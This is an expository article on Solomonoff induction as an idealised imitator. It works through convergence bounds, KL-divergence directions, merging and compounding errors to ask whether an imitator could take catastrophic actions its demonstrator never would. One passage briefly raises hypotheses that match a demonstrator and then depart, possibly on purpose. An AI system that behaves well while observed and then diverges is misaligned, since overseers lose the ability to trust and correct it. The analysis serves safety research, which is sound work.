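# Solomonoff induction as a model of imitation, and what it guarantees about behaviour

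## What is Solomonoff induction, and how can it describe imitation?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It considers every rule that a computer program can express. It starts by giving more weight to rules with shorter programs, then shifts weight towards the rules that fit the symbols seen so far. The researcher Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s as a general theory of learning from data. Nobody can run it exactly, because the calculation never finishes, but theorists use it as an ideal to compare real prediction methods against.

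The sequence can record anything, from daily rainfall to the text of a novel. If it records what a person does, then a forecast of the next symbol is a forecast of the person's next action. A machine that draws an action at random with the forecast probabilities and carries it out is an imitator, and the person it copies is the demonstrator. It is a separate question whether accurate forecasts also keep an imitator from doing things its demonstrator never would, and the answer depends largely on exact definitions.

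### Programs as hypotheses

The underlying task is sequential prediction. Symbols from a finite alphabet arrive one at a time, and before each one arrives, the predictor assigns a probability to every possible symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this task covers classification, curve fitting and other standard learning problems, since one can rewrite each as a sequence to continue.

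A history is everything recorded so far, and a hypothesis is a rule that gives probabilities for the next symbol after any history. To turn "every rule" into a definite set, Solomonoff used the Turing machine, a model of computation that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. In this model, a head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of instructions. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as input and does what that machine would do. Ordinary computers can run any program for the same reason. Once we choose a universal machine, we can use the programs that run on it as the hypotheses.

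A program needs a source of randomness to give probabilities. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) supply each program with the history and an endless series of fair coin flips. The probability that a program gives to a symbol is the chance that it prints that symbol. A program that ignores the coins and prints A gives A a probability of 1. A program that reads two flips and prints B on two heads and A otherwise gives B a probability of 1/4.

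Some programs stop producing output. For example, a program that prints A if the first flip is heads and loops forever if it is tails gives A a probability of 1/2 and B a probability of 0, so the probabilities add up to only 1/2. A probability assignment whose total can fall below 1 in this way is called a semimeasure.

We can't simply exclude such programs, because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that always give an answer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains this with a diagonal argument, which is easiest to follow for programs that turn one whole number into another. Suppose an algorithm could list all such programs that always answer. Then we could write a new program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on the list with input n, and adds 1 to the result. The new program always answers, so it belongs on the list, yet it differs from every program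 there on at least one input. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that sometimes never answer, because the nth program may then give no result to add 1 to. We therefore accept semimeasures so that a machine can enumerate the set of hypotheses.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the prior

The next ingredient is a measure of simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is a thousand 9s in a row, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, and the shortest program that prints it has to spell out the digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), makes the comparison exact. If U is the fixed universal machine, then

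K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

The same definition works for hypotheses, so K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis ν (the Greek letter nu). A different universal machine gives different values of K, but the values for any two machines differ by less than a constant.

Each hypothesis ν has a prior weight w(ν), the share of belief it receives before any data arrive. Solomonoff's rule gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of writing that program by flipping a coin n times. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight.

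The rule needs a restriction on which strings count as programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string counted, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. According to Gács and Vitányi's obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (2011), Solomonoff used an improvised correction for this problem in his first report on the theory, in 1960. The usual remedy now is a prefix-free language, in which no program is the beginning of another. The four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a tiny prefix-free language, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. A universal prefix-free language has infinitely many programs, but their weights still add up to at most 1.

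Different programs can compute the same hypothesis, and their weights add up. The shortest program contributes 2 to the power of −K(ν), which most discussions use as the approximate prior weight.

### Bayes' rule and the mixture

A hypothesis ν gives a whole string x a probability ν(x), which we get by multiplying its forecasts for the symbols of x one after another. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior weight to give the posterior weight, the share of belief that the hypothesis holds after the data:

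w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and makes the shares add up to 1. It is also the central object of the theory, the universal mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi):

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν.

Some authors write M for it. The forecast that the next symbol will be b is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, with the posterior weights as the weights of the average:

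ξ(b | x) = Σ w(ν | x) · ν(b | x) = ξ(xb) / ξ(x)

Here xb is the string x followed by b. We get the second equality by substituting the formula for the posterior weight and using ν(x)ν(b | x) = ν(xb).

Gács and Vitányi start from another picture of ξ, in which a universal machine runs an endless string of coin flips as its program. Up to the choice of machine, ξ(x) is the chance that the output begins with x. We can picture forecasting as running a vast number of these machines, each with its own coin flips, discarding those whose output disagrees with the record so far, and counting what the rest print next. Short programs come up more often in random flips, so more of the remaining machines run them.

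### An example with three programs

Suppose that only three programs are in play. All three are deterministic, and they have lengths of 5, 8 and 12 bits.

| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Share at the start | Share after nine A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 1/32 | 88.3% | 8/9 |
| A for nine steps, then B | 8 | 1/256 | 11.0% | 1/9 |
| Alternate A and B | 12 | 1/4096 | 0.7% | 0 |

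All three programs predict the first A, so their relative weights don't change. The alternating program gave the second A a probability of 0, so that A rules it out. The two remaining programs both give every A through step nine a probability of 1. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by 1, and their odds stay at the prior value of 1/32 to 1/256, or 8 to 1. At step ten the two programs disagree for the first time, and the forecast probability of B is 1/9.

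The nine A's observed so far don't count against a switch to B, because the second program also predicted them all. In general, data cannot distinguish between hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far, even if one of them later departs from the pattern. If the switch came after a thousand steps, a thousand A's would not count against it either, and the odds would depend only on how many extra bits the program needs to specify the number 1,000. Round numbers take few bits to specify. An arbitrary number below a million takes about 20, which makes a switch at that particular step very improbable. The figure of 1/9 applies only to the toy case, because the full mixture contains programs for every possible switching step.

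If the tenth symbol is A, the second program drops out and the forecast for A returns to 1.

### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Levin

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, places the theory in a long line of attempts, from Leibniz to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, to reduce reasoning from evidence to calculation. Solomonoff had attended Carnap's lectures in Chicago and wrote the 1960 report to repair the shortcomings of Carnap's logic of induction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave a fuller statement with four models of prediction. One of them derives the prior probability of a sequence from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Solomonoff said the paper contained few rigorous results. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same measure of complexity, now called Kolmogorov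 complexity, in 1963 and 1964 while working on randomness and information.

Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin put the theory on a rigorous footing around 1970. Levin's framework introduced the semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise towards the true value. Levin showed that this class contains members that dominate all the others. For the mixture ξ, dominance means that for every hypothesis μ (the Greek letter mu) and every string x,

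ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x).

The inequality holds because ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ) · μ(x). So ξ gives every string, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff credits Levin with the inequality and describes the 1978 theorem that relies on it. Under this theorem, the expected total of the squared forecasting errors is finite when a computable process generates the sequence.

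Solomonoff never favoured semimeasures, and his 2008 paper *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* still rescales the forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1. Levin and others preferred to let the sum fall below 1, because after rescaling a computer can no longer approximate ξ from below.

Researchers also disagree about what the preference for short programs contributes. Rathmanner and Hutter present it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Sterkenburg is sceptical because the proof of reliability uses dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis start with some positive weight. Sterkenburg seems right about this, but a hypothesis's simplicity does determine how large its weight is. In the three-program example, the prior odds alone determined how likely B was at step ten.

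### From predictor to imitator

The mixture is a candidate model of imitation because it includes every computable way of behaving. *Solomonoff induction*, an article on the reference site Arbital, notes that the mixture even contains an exact copy of the reader, with a very low weight because a person's description is so long. This assumes that a program could reproduce how the reader chooses. The assumption that the demonstrator is exactly one of the hypotheses is called realisability.

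From here on μ stands for the demonstrator, as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history. In the set-up that Cohen and colleagues used in 2024, the history alternates between actions and observations:

a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ a₃ o₃ …

An action is whatever the demonstrator or imitator does at a step, and an observation is what the world returns. The demonstrator chooses the first k actions, and the imitator takes over at step k + 1. The imitator computes the probability ξ(a | history) for every possible action a, draws one action according to these probabilities, and takes it. It then adds the action and the resulting observation to the history and uses the updated history to compute the probabilities for the next step.

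Planning ahead also requires forecasts of observations, but a program's accuracy on one kind of forecast should not increase its weight for the other. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep two sets of posterior weights, one based only on how well each program forecasts actions and the other only on how well it forecasts observations. A program that forecasts the weather perfectly but the demonstrator's actions poorly gains no influence over what the imitator does.

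The demonstrator and the world may both behave randomly and depend on everything that has happened so far, and neither has to be simple or repetitive. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with an employee of an expensive travel agency who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star and whether it offers many vegetarian dishes. Some clients want a feature every time, while others want it on one night in three or two nights in three. The imitator tries to match these probabilities, even though the employee works by intuition and could not write them down.

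The example also shows why an imitator should sample from its forecast instead of always taking the most probable action. If a client wants vegetarian dishes on two nights out of three, an imitator that always took the most probable action would send the client to a vegetarian restaurant every night, which the employee would not do.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that Solomonoff induction is not a realistic algorithm, but they defend its use as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if an imitator of this kind goes wrong, we should be wary of similar trouble as practical systems become more careful and open-minded. This is a reason to look for a problem in practical systems, but it does not show that any particular system has one.

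### Forecasts, actions and events

"The imitator behaves like the demonstrator" can mean at least three things, and a proof of one is not a proof of the others.

Accurate forecasting is the weakest standard. It requires ξ(a | history) to be close to μ(a | history) on the histories that arise while the demonstrator is acting. A predictor can meet this standard without acting in the world.

Acting like the demonstrator requires more than predicting it well, because the imitator must also match the demonstrator in histories that its own actions helped to produce. The imitator also samples its actions from its forecasts, so small errors can add up over time. If it gives a probability of one in a thousand at every step to an action the demonstrator never takes, each forecast is excellent. Over a thousand steps, though, the chance that the imitator takes the action at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,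 or about 63 percent.

People who deploy an imitator usually care most about the third thing, similar events in the world. In this literature, an event is a set of histories, such as all those in which a client leaves the agency. An event that would be improbable if the demonstrator acted throughout should also be improbable when the imitator acts. Cohen and colleagues took this as the goal of their 2021 paper, and noted that a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. At the travel agency, a client who insists on starred restaurants may quit over one without a star, even if the imitator matched the employee on every other night. Different actions can also lead to the same event, as when two drivers take different streets to the same address.

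The probability of a full history is a product with one factor for each action and one for each observation. After the same history, the observation factors are the same whether the imitator or the demonstrator is acting. If we divide a history's probability under the imitator by its probability under the demonstrator, these factors cancel, leaving the ratios of the action probabilities multiplied together over the whole run. Any difference between the two in how likely an event is must therefore come from their action probabilities.

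### KL divergence

A standard way to measure the gap between two probability assignments is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For assignments P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all outcomes x.

The divergence between P and Q is the expected logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's when the outcomes come from P. It is the average amount of evidence that each outcome provides for P over Q, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Over a whole run, the divergence between two ways of acting is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

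KL divergence is not symmetric, and step ten of the three-program example shows how greatly the two directions can differ. The demonstrator there is the program that always chooses A, while the imitator chooses A with probability 8/9 and B with probability 1/9.

If the demonstrator produces the outcomes, the only outcome is A, and KL(demonstrator||imitator) is log(9/8), about 0.17 bits. An observer who sees the demonstrator choose A therefore learns very little about which of the two is acting.

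If the imitator produces the outcomes, B occurs one time in nine. The demonstrator gives B a probability of 0, so a single B would prove that the demonstrator was not acting. Dividing by that 0 makes the ratio inside the logarithm infinite, so KL(imitator||demonstrator) is infinite too.

The two directions would still differ if the demonstrator chose B once in a thousand times instead of never, coming to about 0.16 and 0.61 bits. The first direction averages over what the demonstrator does, so actions the demonstrator rarely takes contribute little to it. The second averages over what the imitator does, so it grows large when the imitator takes actions that the demonstrator rarely or never takes.

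For safety, KL(imitator||demonstrator) is the more informative direction. If it is finite, anything impossible for the demonstrator is also impossible for the imitator. But a Bayesian imitator learns from data the demonstrator produced, and Cohen and colleagues point out that such learning reliably makes only the other direction, KL(demonstrator||imitator), small.

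## How closely does the predictor match a demonstrator it only watches?

Suppose the demonstrator chooses every action, while the predictor watches and forecasts the next one. If the demonstrator μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture ξ, the expected total of ξ's forecasting errors is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of μ's shortest program, even over an endless run. The proof is short, and its steps show which kinds of error the guarantee leaves unlimited.

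### The convergence theorem

Let x be a run of n actions, aₜ the action at step t, and hₜ the history before it. As before, μ(x) and ξ(x) are the products of the forecasts μ(aₜ | hₜ) and ξ(aₜ | hₜ). We can leave out the probabilities of the world's responses because the proof uses only the ratio of μ(x) and ξ(x), in which they cancel.

The proof in Hutter (2007), *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, starts from dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x). Dividing both sides by w(μ) · ξ(x) and taking natural logarithms gives

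ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ).

This holds for every run x, however long or improbable. Next, the logarithm turns the products into sums (the chain rule):

ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) = Σ ln( μ(aₜ | hₜ) / ξ(aₜ | hₜ) ), summed over t = 1, …, n.

On a particular run, some terms of this sum may be negative, because ξ may happen to give the chosen action a higher probability than μ does. We therefore average over the runs that the demonstrator produces. Given the history hₜ, the average of the term for step t is the KL divergence from the demonstrator's forecast to the predictor's, KL(μ||ξ), which is never negative. So

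expected Σ KL(μ||ξ) at step t ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ).

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the same bound applies to an endless run. Under the universal prior, w(μ) is about 2^(−K(μ)), so the bound is about K(μ) · ln 2, or 0.693 · K(μ).

This limit can be read in terms of data compression. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that an outcome of probability p can be encoded in roughly log₂(1/p) bits. A code based on ξ therefore needs at most about K(μ) more bits to record a run than a code based on μ, where K(μ) is the number of bits needed to put the demonstrator's program at the start of the file. Young (2026) states the guarantee in this form in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* and extends it to collections of sequences, which are closer to the data used to train language models.

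In the three-program example from the previous section, the predictor's total log loss exactly equals the limit. The program that always chooses A starts with a share of 128/145, so the limit is ln(145/128), or 0.125. At step two the forecast for A is 144/145, which gives a loss of 0.007. At step ten it is 8/9, which gives a loss of 0.118. The loss at every other step is zero.

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem about squared errors follows from the same inequality. For any two probability assignments over the same actions, the sum of the squared differences is at most the KL divergence. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use this fact to obtain

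expected Σ ( μ(a | hₜ) − ξ(a | hₜ) )² ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ), summed over all steps t and all actions a.

An infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the forecasts of ξ converge to those of μ with probability 1. The expected number of steps at which the forecast for at least one action is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w(μ))/ε².

### A budget of 693 nats

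KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a demonstrator with K(μ) = 1,000 bits, the limit is 1,000 · ln 2, or about 693 nats, and every forecasting error counts toward it.

Suppose this demonstrator has exactly one action it would take at each step. If ξ gives total probability q to the wrong actions, that step adds ln(1/(1 − q)) nats to the total log loss. The table gives the number of such steps the bound on that loss allows if there are no other errors.

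| Probability on wrong actions | Cost of one step in nats | Steps the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 150 |
| 1/2 | 0.693 | 1,000 |
| 1/10 | 0.105 | 6,600 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.001 | 693,000 |

The loss at each step is at least q. So if the predictor drew a guess from its forecast at every step, while the demonstrator kept choosing the actions, the expected number of wrong guesses over all time would be at most 693.

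The total error in a single run is also very unlikely to be far above ln(1/w(μ)). Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, measure the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over actions of (√ξ − √μ)², which is never larger than the KL divergence. They prove that the probability of the total exceeding ln(1/w(μ)) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For the 1,000-bit demonstrator, ln(1/w(μ)) is about 693, and the chance of exceeding it by 20 or more is less than 1 in 22,000.

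A 1,000-bit program is only 125 bytes long, about the length of one sentence. A program for a person's behaviour would have to be far longer. If it took a gigabyte, the limit would be about 5.5 billion nats, enough for 8 billion steps at which a wrong action has probability 1/2. The limit also depends on the universal machine, and Young notes that a sufficiently poor choice can make it arbitrarily large.

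Hutter argues that no other prior could do substantially better. For any other prior that a short program can compute, ln(1/w(μ)) is at least K(μ) · ln 2, up to a constant. A counting argument also shows that for most demonstrators, any predictor must make a number of errors proportional to K(μ). This partly answers Sterkenburg's doubt about the value of simplicity. Any positive weight on the demonstrator would make the total finite, but the universal prior makes it nearly as small as possible for every demonstrator at once.

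### When the errors occur

The bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. Poland and Hutter warn that one cannot derive a rate of convergence from it, because the errors need not shrink steadily.

One of their examples shows how late the largest errors can come. There are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses. One is the demonstrator, which always chooses 1. Each of the other 999 starts by choosing 1 and switches permanently to 0 at a different step from 1 to 999, so the first switches immediately. At each of these steps, one hypothesis switches and is ruled out because the demonstrator chooses 1. The mixture gives 0 a probability of 1/1,000 at step 1, 1/501 at step 500 and 1/2 at step 999. Its forecasts get worse for 999 steps and then become perfect. The total log loss is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, which is the most the bound allows.

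In the full mixture, a switch in behaviour is more likely at a step whose number is simple. Hutter finds that after n ones in a row, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 2 to the power of −K(n), up to a constant factor. For most n this is below 1/n, but it jumps when n has a short description. If the ones record daily sunrises, the mixture assigns a higher probability to a missing sunrise on day 2²⁰ than on a nearby day whose number has no short description. Hutter calls such dates magic numbers and cites the worries about computer systems on 1 January 2000 as a sign that this behaviour is not wholly absurd.

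Whether this convergence counts as fast or slow depends on how one measures it. On any sequence that a program can generate, the error is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, which Rathmanner and Hutter regard as fast convergence in practice. But larger errors can still occur at steps whose number is simple, and there is always another such step ahead. The largest error still to come therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the convergence as slow in this sense. This second measure is the relevant one for someone deciding when it is safe to stop checking the predictor, and no one can compute a step after which the largest remaining error stays below a chosen level.

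If we restart the proof after a history h, with the posterior weight in place of the prior weight, we find that the expected total future error is at most ln(1/w(μ|h)). After nine A's in the three-program example, this limit is ln(9/8), or 0.118 nats, and all of that error falls at step ten. But to use the limit, we have to know w(μ|h), and therefore which hypothesis is the demonstrator.

### Which errors the budget counts

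The theorem averages over histories, weighting each by how often the demonstrator produces it. Suppose a history arises once in a billion runs, and the predictor gives the demonstrator's next action there a probability of one in a million. The loss at that step is 13.8 nats when it occurs, but it adds only 0.000000014 nats to the expected total. The theorem does not constrain the forecasts on histories that the demonstrator never produces. This matters once the imitator's own actions can lead to such histories.

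The predictor's loss also doesn't depend on how much harm an error would do. It increases by 0.001 nats whether the predictor gives a probability of 1/1,000 to a spelling mistake or to wiring a client's savings to a stranger.

We can try to fix this by assigning each wrong guess a loss between 0 and 1. Hutter proves a version of the theorem for a predictor that always makes the guess with the lowest expected loss. If someone who knew μ would lose nothing, the predictor's expected total loss is at most 2 · ln(1/w(μ)), which is about 1,386 for the 1,000-bit demonstrator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the same bound as a number of errors, about 1.4 for each bit of a program that generates the sequence. If a disaster has a loss of 1 and a spelling mistake a loss close to 0, the bound still allows more than a thousand disasters.

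The squared-error bound makes the difference between ξ(a|h) and μ(a|h) small, but the ratio ξ(a|h)/μ(a|h) can still be enormous when μ(a|h) is tiny. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, the demonstrator chooses 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³) and otherwise chooses 0, so it has a 45 percent chance of never choosing 1. If it never does, the predictor gives a 1 at step n a probability of about 2 to the power of −K(n), which is always at least a constant times 1/n². The ratio therefore grows at least in proportion to n. At step 1,000, the demonstrator's probability of choosing 1 is one in two billion, while the predictor's is at least about one in a million, give or take the constant. The squared error is negligible because both probabilities are close to zero, but for an action that must almost never happen, the predictor's probability is too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

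### From forecasts to events

If an event B, such as the loss of a client's savings, is very improbable under μ, we can ask how probable it is under ξ.

Dominance cannot show that an event B is improbable under the mixture, because it gives only a lower bound, ξ(B) ≥ w(μ) · μ(B). This bound ensures that the mixture never rules out anything the demonstrator might bring about. But if μ(B) = 0, it reduces to ξ(B) ≥ 0, which is true of any event.

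For an upper limit, we write out the mixture's weighted average after a history h and separate the demonstrator from the rest:

ξ(B|h) = w(μ|h) · μ(B|h) + Σ w(ν|h) · ν(B|h), summed over all hypotheses ν other than μ.

We know nothing about how likely the other hypotheses make B, except that no probability exceeds 1. Their shares add up to 1 − w(μ|h), so

ξ(B|h) ≤ w(μ|h) · μ(B|h) + 1 − w(μ|h).

The two sides of the inequality are equal at step ten of the three-program example. The demonstrator never chooses B at that step, its share is 8/9, and the mixture gives B the remaining 1/9. The inequality therefore can't be tightened if we know only the demonstrator's share.

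The inequality is also weak unless the demonstrator's share, w(μ|h), is extremely close to 1. If the demonstrator would cause a disaster once in a million runs and has a share of 99 percent, the inequality allows the predictor a disaster probability of about 1 percent, which is ten thousand times higher. Lowering that limit to two in a million requires a share of at least 99.9999 percent. At the start, when the share is 2 to the power of −1,000, the inequality allows almost any probability.

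Watching the demonstrator for longer need not bring the share close to 1, because hypotheses that make the same forecasts keep their relative weights, as in the three-program example. An example from Poland and Hutter can be read as two models of a demonstrator. The first has a prior weight of 2/3 and treats every choice as a fair coin flip. The second has a prior weight of 1/3 and differs only in that the opening choice is always 1. If the demonstrator opens with 1, the first model's weight halves relative to the second's, so each has a share of 1/2. The shares then stay at 1/2 forever, because the models make the same forecasts for all later choices.

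That rival hypothesis is harmless because it gives every later event the same probability as the fair-coin model does. A hypothesis that has matched the demonstrator so far but will depart from it next year keeps its share of the posterior weight in the same way, and that share does affect the predicted probability of later events. Whether some hypotheses might depart on purpose is a separate question, but Bayes' rule updates their weights the same way in either case.

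In the long run, the predictor matches the demonstrator more closely than the inequality suggests. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the universal mixture merges strongly with every computable demonstrator. This means that, with probability 1, the largest gap between ξ(B|h) and μ(B|h) tends to zero as the history h grows, where B ranges over all events, including those that depend on the whole infinite future. Blackwell and Dubins proved the underlying theorem in 1962. The convergence holds even if w(μ|h) stays at 1/2, because any hypothesis that keeps a share of the weight forever makes predictions that converge to the demonstrator's.

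We can't compute when merging will bring the predictor's probabilities close to the demonstrator's, for the same reason as with forecasts. Merging also concerns only the difference between the probabilities, not their ratio. At any particular moment, an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs may still have a probability of one in a thousand under ξ. To get an upper limit on an event's probability from the start of learning, Cohen and colleagues had to change the imitator so that it sometimes asks the demonstrator to act.

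All of this assumes that μ is among the hypotheses, and recent work still depends on that assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the convergence theorem to agents that predict one another and themselves, and much of the paper is about constructing a set of hypotheses that is sure to contain the truth.

### Following the single most probable hypothesis

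Averaging over every hypothesis takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to find the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight and use only its forecasts. Poland and Hutter study this approach, which they call minimum description length (MDL). They point out that many common methods work roughly this way, including fitting one neural network with a penalty for complexity.

The squared errors of this predictor also have a finite expected total, but Poland and Hutter prove a limit of 21/w(μ), which is much larger than the mixture's ln(1/w(μ)). For a demonstrator with K(μ) = 1,000 bits, 1/w(μ) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the mixture's limit is about 693 and this predictor's is 21 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 303 digits.

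When all the hypotheses are deterministic, counting them explains the difference. The prior weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/w(μ) hypotheses can start with at least as much weight as the demonstrator. The predictor follows one of these at a time and discards it after its first mistake, so each can cause one completely confident mistake before the predictor reaches the demonstrator. In the mixture, each hypothesis influences the prediction only in proportion to its share of the total weight. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* compares the mixture to a very large committee with weighted votes.

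The example with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses shows that the gap is real. If ties break unluckily, the single-hypothesis predictor at every step picks the hypothesis that is about to switch, and makes 999 confident mistakes in a row. Poland and Hutter also analyse a more careful variant, which searches for the best hypothesis again for each possible next symbol, but it stays at a probability of 1/2 for all 999 steps. The mixture would make about 6.5 wrong guesses in expectation over the same steps.

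*Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* examines a related predictor, which scores each continuation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For an environment that takes 500 bits to describe, the proven limit on this predictor's errors allows 2⁵⁰⁰ maximally wrong forecasts. With some reasonable universal machines, it makes 2⁶⁴ − 2 errors on a sequence of only zeros.

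Relying on one hypothesis does not always go this badly. Poland and Hutter also consider a fair coin when the rival hypotheses are coins with slightly different biases. The total error again grows in proportion to 1/w(μ), but it is spread over many steps, with the error at step n falling roughly as 1/n for a very long time. They call this tolerable in practice. The problem is serious when many rivals match the demonstrator perfectly and then depart from it one after another. These cases also matter most for an imitator's safety, so the accuracy of the full mixture is weak evidence about a system that settles on one explanation of its data.

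### Individual random sequences

The theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, so convergence may still fail on a set of runs with total probability zero. For decades, researchers hoped to show that all these exceptions were detectably atypical of the demonstrator, as an endless run of heads would be for a fair coin.

Per Martin-Löf gave the standard way to make this precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every test for randomness that an algorithm could carry out. Levin showed that this is equivalent to the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) staying below some constant as the sequence grows. The demonstrator's posterior weight w(μ|x) equals w(μ) · μ(x)/ξ(x), so these are the sequences on which that weight stays above some positive constant. One would expect the mixture to predict well on all of them.

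Hutter and Muchnik proved that the predictor's probabilities sometimes fail to converge to the demonstrator's. They constructed a universal mixture and a sequence that is random for a fair coin. On that sequence, at a fixed fraction of the steps, the mixture forever gives the next symbol a probability of at least 2/3 when the correct probability is 1/2.

*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. It treats an infinite sequence of bits as a number between 0 and 1, and chooses a random number α that an algorithm can approximate from below but never compute exactly. It then adds a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below α. Suppose the bits so far match α and the next bit of α is 0. Any number with a 1 there instead is larger than α, so the hypothesis predicts 0 with certainty. This is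 correct for α, but a fair coin would give 0 a probability of only 1/2. If the hypothesis has enough weight in the mixture, it keeps pulling the forecasts away from 1/2. The hypothesis is a semimeasure, so the problem can arise when the mixture includes semimeasures.

This left open whether a better-chosen universal mixture would avoid the failure. Lattimore and Hutter, in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that no universal mixture converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended both results from the fair coin to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition. He took them as further evidence against the idea that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard for learning.

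These failures matter little for imitation. When the demonstrator acts, the runs on which they occur have total probability zero, so they add nothing to the chance of a bad event. Late errors on ordinary runs are a much larger concern.

Other predictors do converge on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik built one by leaving out most of the semimeasures, so it no longer dominates every hypothesis in the original class. Milovanov's predictor uses a single best explanation, with an extra penalty for complexity. Milovanov proves an upper bound on its total squared error that grows in proportion to K(μ) · 2^(1.5 · K(μ)). No known example requires an exponential bound for this predictor, and Milovanov leaves open whether a much smaller bound holds.

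## What changes when the imitator's own actions enter the history?

The convergence theorem averages over histories in which the demonstrator chose every action. Once the history includes the imitator's own actions, one step of the proof no longer holds.

The first part of the proof still holds: ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w(μ)) on every run x, whoever produced it. The proof then averages this over runs. Each step contributes KL(μ||ξ), which is never negative, when the demonstrator chooses the actions, but −KL(ξ||μ), which is never positive, when the imitator draws them from ξ. In the second case the average is at most zero, so the inequality holds for any imitator, however bad.

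An imitator that acts can go wrong in two ways that a passive predictor cannot. Its mistakes can lead to situations that the demonstrator never reached, and its past actions can distort its forecasts.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Most theory of imitation concerns repeated episodes, in which the demonstrator performs a task for T steps and then everything resets. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a predictor to the recorded actions and then lets it act. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such an imitator's errors can compound.

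Suppose the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator reaches. If it stays in those situations for T steps, it makes Tε mistakes on average. But one mistake can take it somewhere the recordings don't cover, such as the verge of a road, and every later action may then be wrong. The chance of making any mistake in a run is at most Tε, and a run contains at most T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and runs of 1,000 steps, the imitator averages 0.1 mistakes per run if it stays in the demonstrator's situations, but the upper bound is 100 if it can leave them.

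Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth is quadratic. Its formula gives about 47 mistakes for the same error rate and length. They also show that the growth is only linear when the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. If one wrong action costs at most u when the demonstrator takes over immediately, the total extra cost is at most uTε, provided ε is measured in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. Their method, DAgger, lowers that error rate by running the imitator, asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations the imitator reached, and retraining on the answers.

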